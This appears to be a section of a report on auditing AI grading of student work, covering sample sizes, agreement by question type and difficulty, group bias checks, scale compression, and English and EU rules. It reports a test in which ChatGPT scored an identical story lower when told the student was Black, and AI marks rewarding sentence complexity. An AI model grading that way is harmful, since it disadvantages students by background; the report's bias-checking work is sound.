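Published sample sizes don't always account for several answers, essays or plots coming from the same student or submission. The 1,200 answers on the Linux exam came from about 87 students, judging by the reported grade percentages. Yeadon and colleagues counted their 275 essays as 55 scripts, because each student had written five essays that markers graded together. But they counted 1,400 plots separately, even though these came from 100 submissions with 14 plots each.

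### Question types and groups of students

The average difference between AI and teaching-assistant grades can be zero even when the AI grades one group of students too low. This happens, for example, if the AI gives 900 students 0.2 points too many and 100 students 1.8 points too few.

Question type is the easiest thing to check. Yeadon and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 on physics plots and near zero on essays from the same degree programme. Guessing in advance which questions will cause trouble is less reliable. The Linux study sorted its questions into four levels of difficulty and concluded that agreement falls steadily as difficulty rises. Its own figures for the rubric prompt don't show that:

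| Model | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| GLM 5 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

(The values are intraclass correlations with the instructors' consensus.)

The basic check for bias against a group of students, such as those writing in a second language, is the average difference between the AI's and the TAs' grades in that group, with its confidence interval. Smaller groups have wider intervals. If the differences vary as much as they did at Irvine, the interval is about ±0.4 points for 25 answers from 25 students and ±0.1 for 400 answers from 400 students. An examiner who checks twenty groups should expect about one to look biased by chance, and should retest any such group on new work.

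AI marking can compress the scale, which complicates comparisons between groups of students. The average slope for the three models on the psychology assignments was 0.27. At that slope, two groups that are 10 marks apart under human marking would be only 2.7 apart under AI marking. The weaker group would gain 7.3 marks relative to the stronger one, even if the AI treated equally good work from both groups in the same way. Examiners should therefore also compare students from different groups whose work is of similar quality.

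Corsi and colleagues found that measurable features of the writing, together with the university, explained 39% of the variance in the AI's average marks but only 11% in the human marks. Greater sentence complexity was associated with higher AI marks but had no detectable relationship with the human marks. This is a reason to look for language bias, because students who write in simpler English could lose marks, though the study did not compare students by language background.

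Another test is to change only what the AI is told about the student. In May 2024, Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade story twice. ChatGPT scored it 1 out of 2 when told the student was "White", then 0 when told the student was "Black". A single pair of runs can't show that the label caused the difference, because the score might have changed anyway. Repeating the test many times on many answers would show whether labels affect scores. Removing names and labels before grading is sensible, but the writing can still hint at a student's background.

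None of these checks detects a bias against a group that the AI and the TAs share.

### Rules in England and the European Union

Yeadon and colleagues report that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, has stressed that using AI as the sole means of awarding marks does not comply with its current regulations. Ofqual oversees qualifications such as GCSEs and A-levels but not university degrees. Yeadon and colleagues also note that the EU's AI Act classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as "high-risk". The Act imposes duties on such systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Sending only the doubtful answers to a person may not satisfy a rule like Ofqual's, because AI would still be the only marker of the rest.
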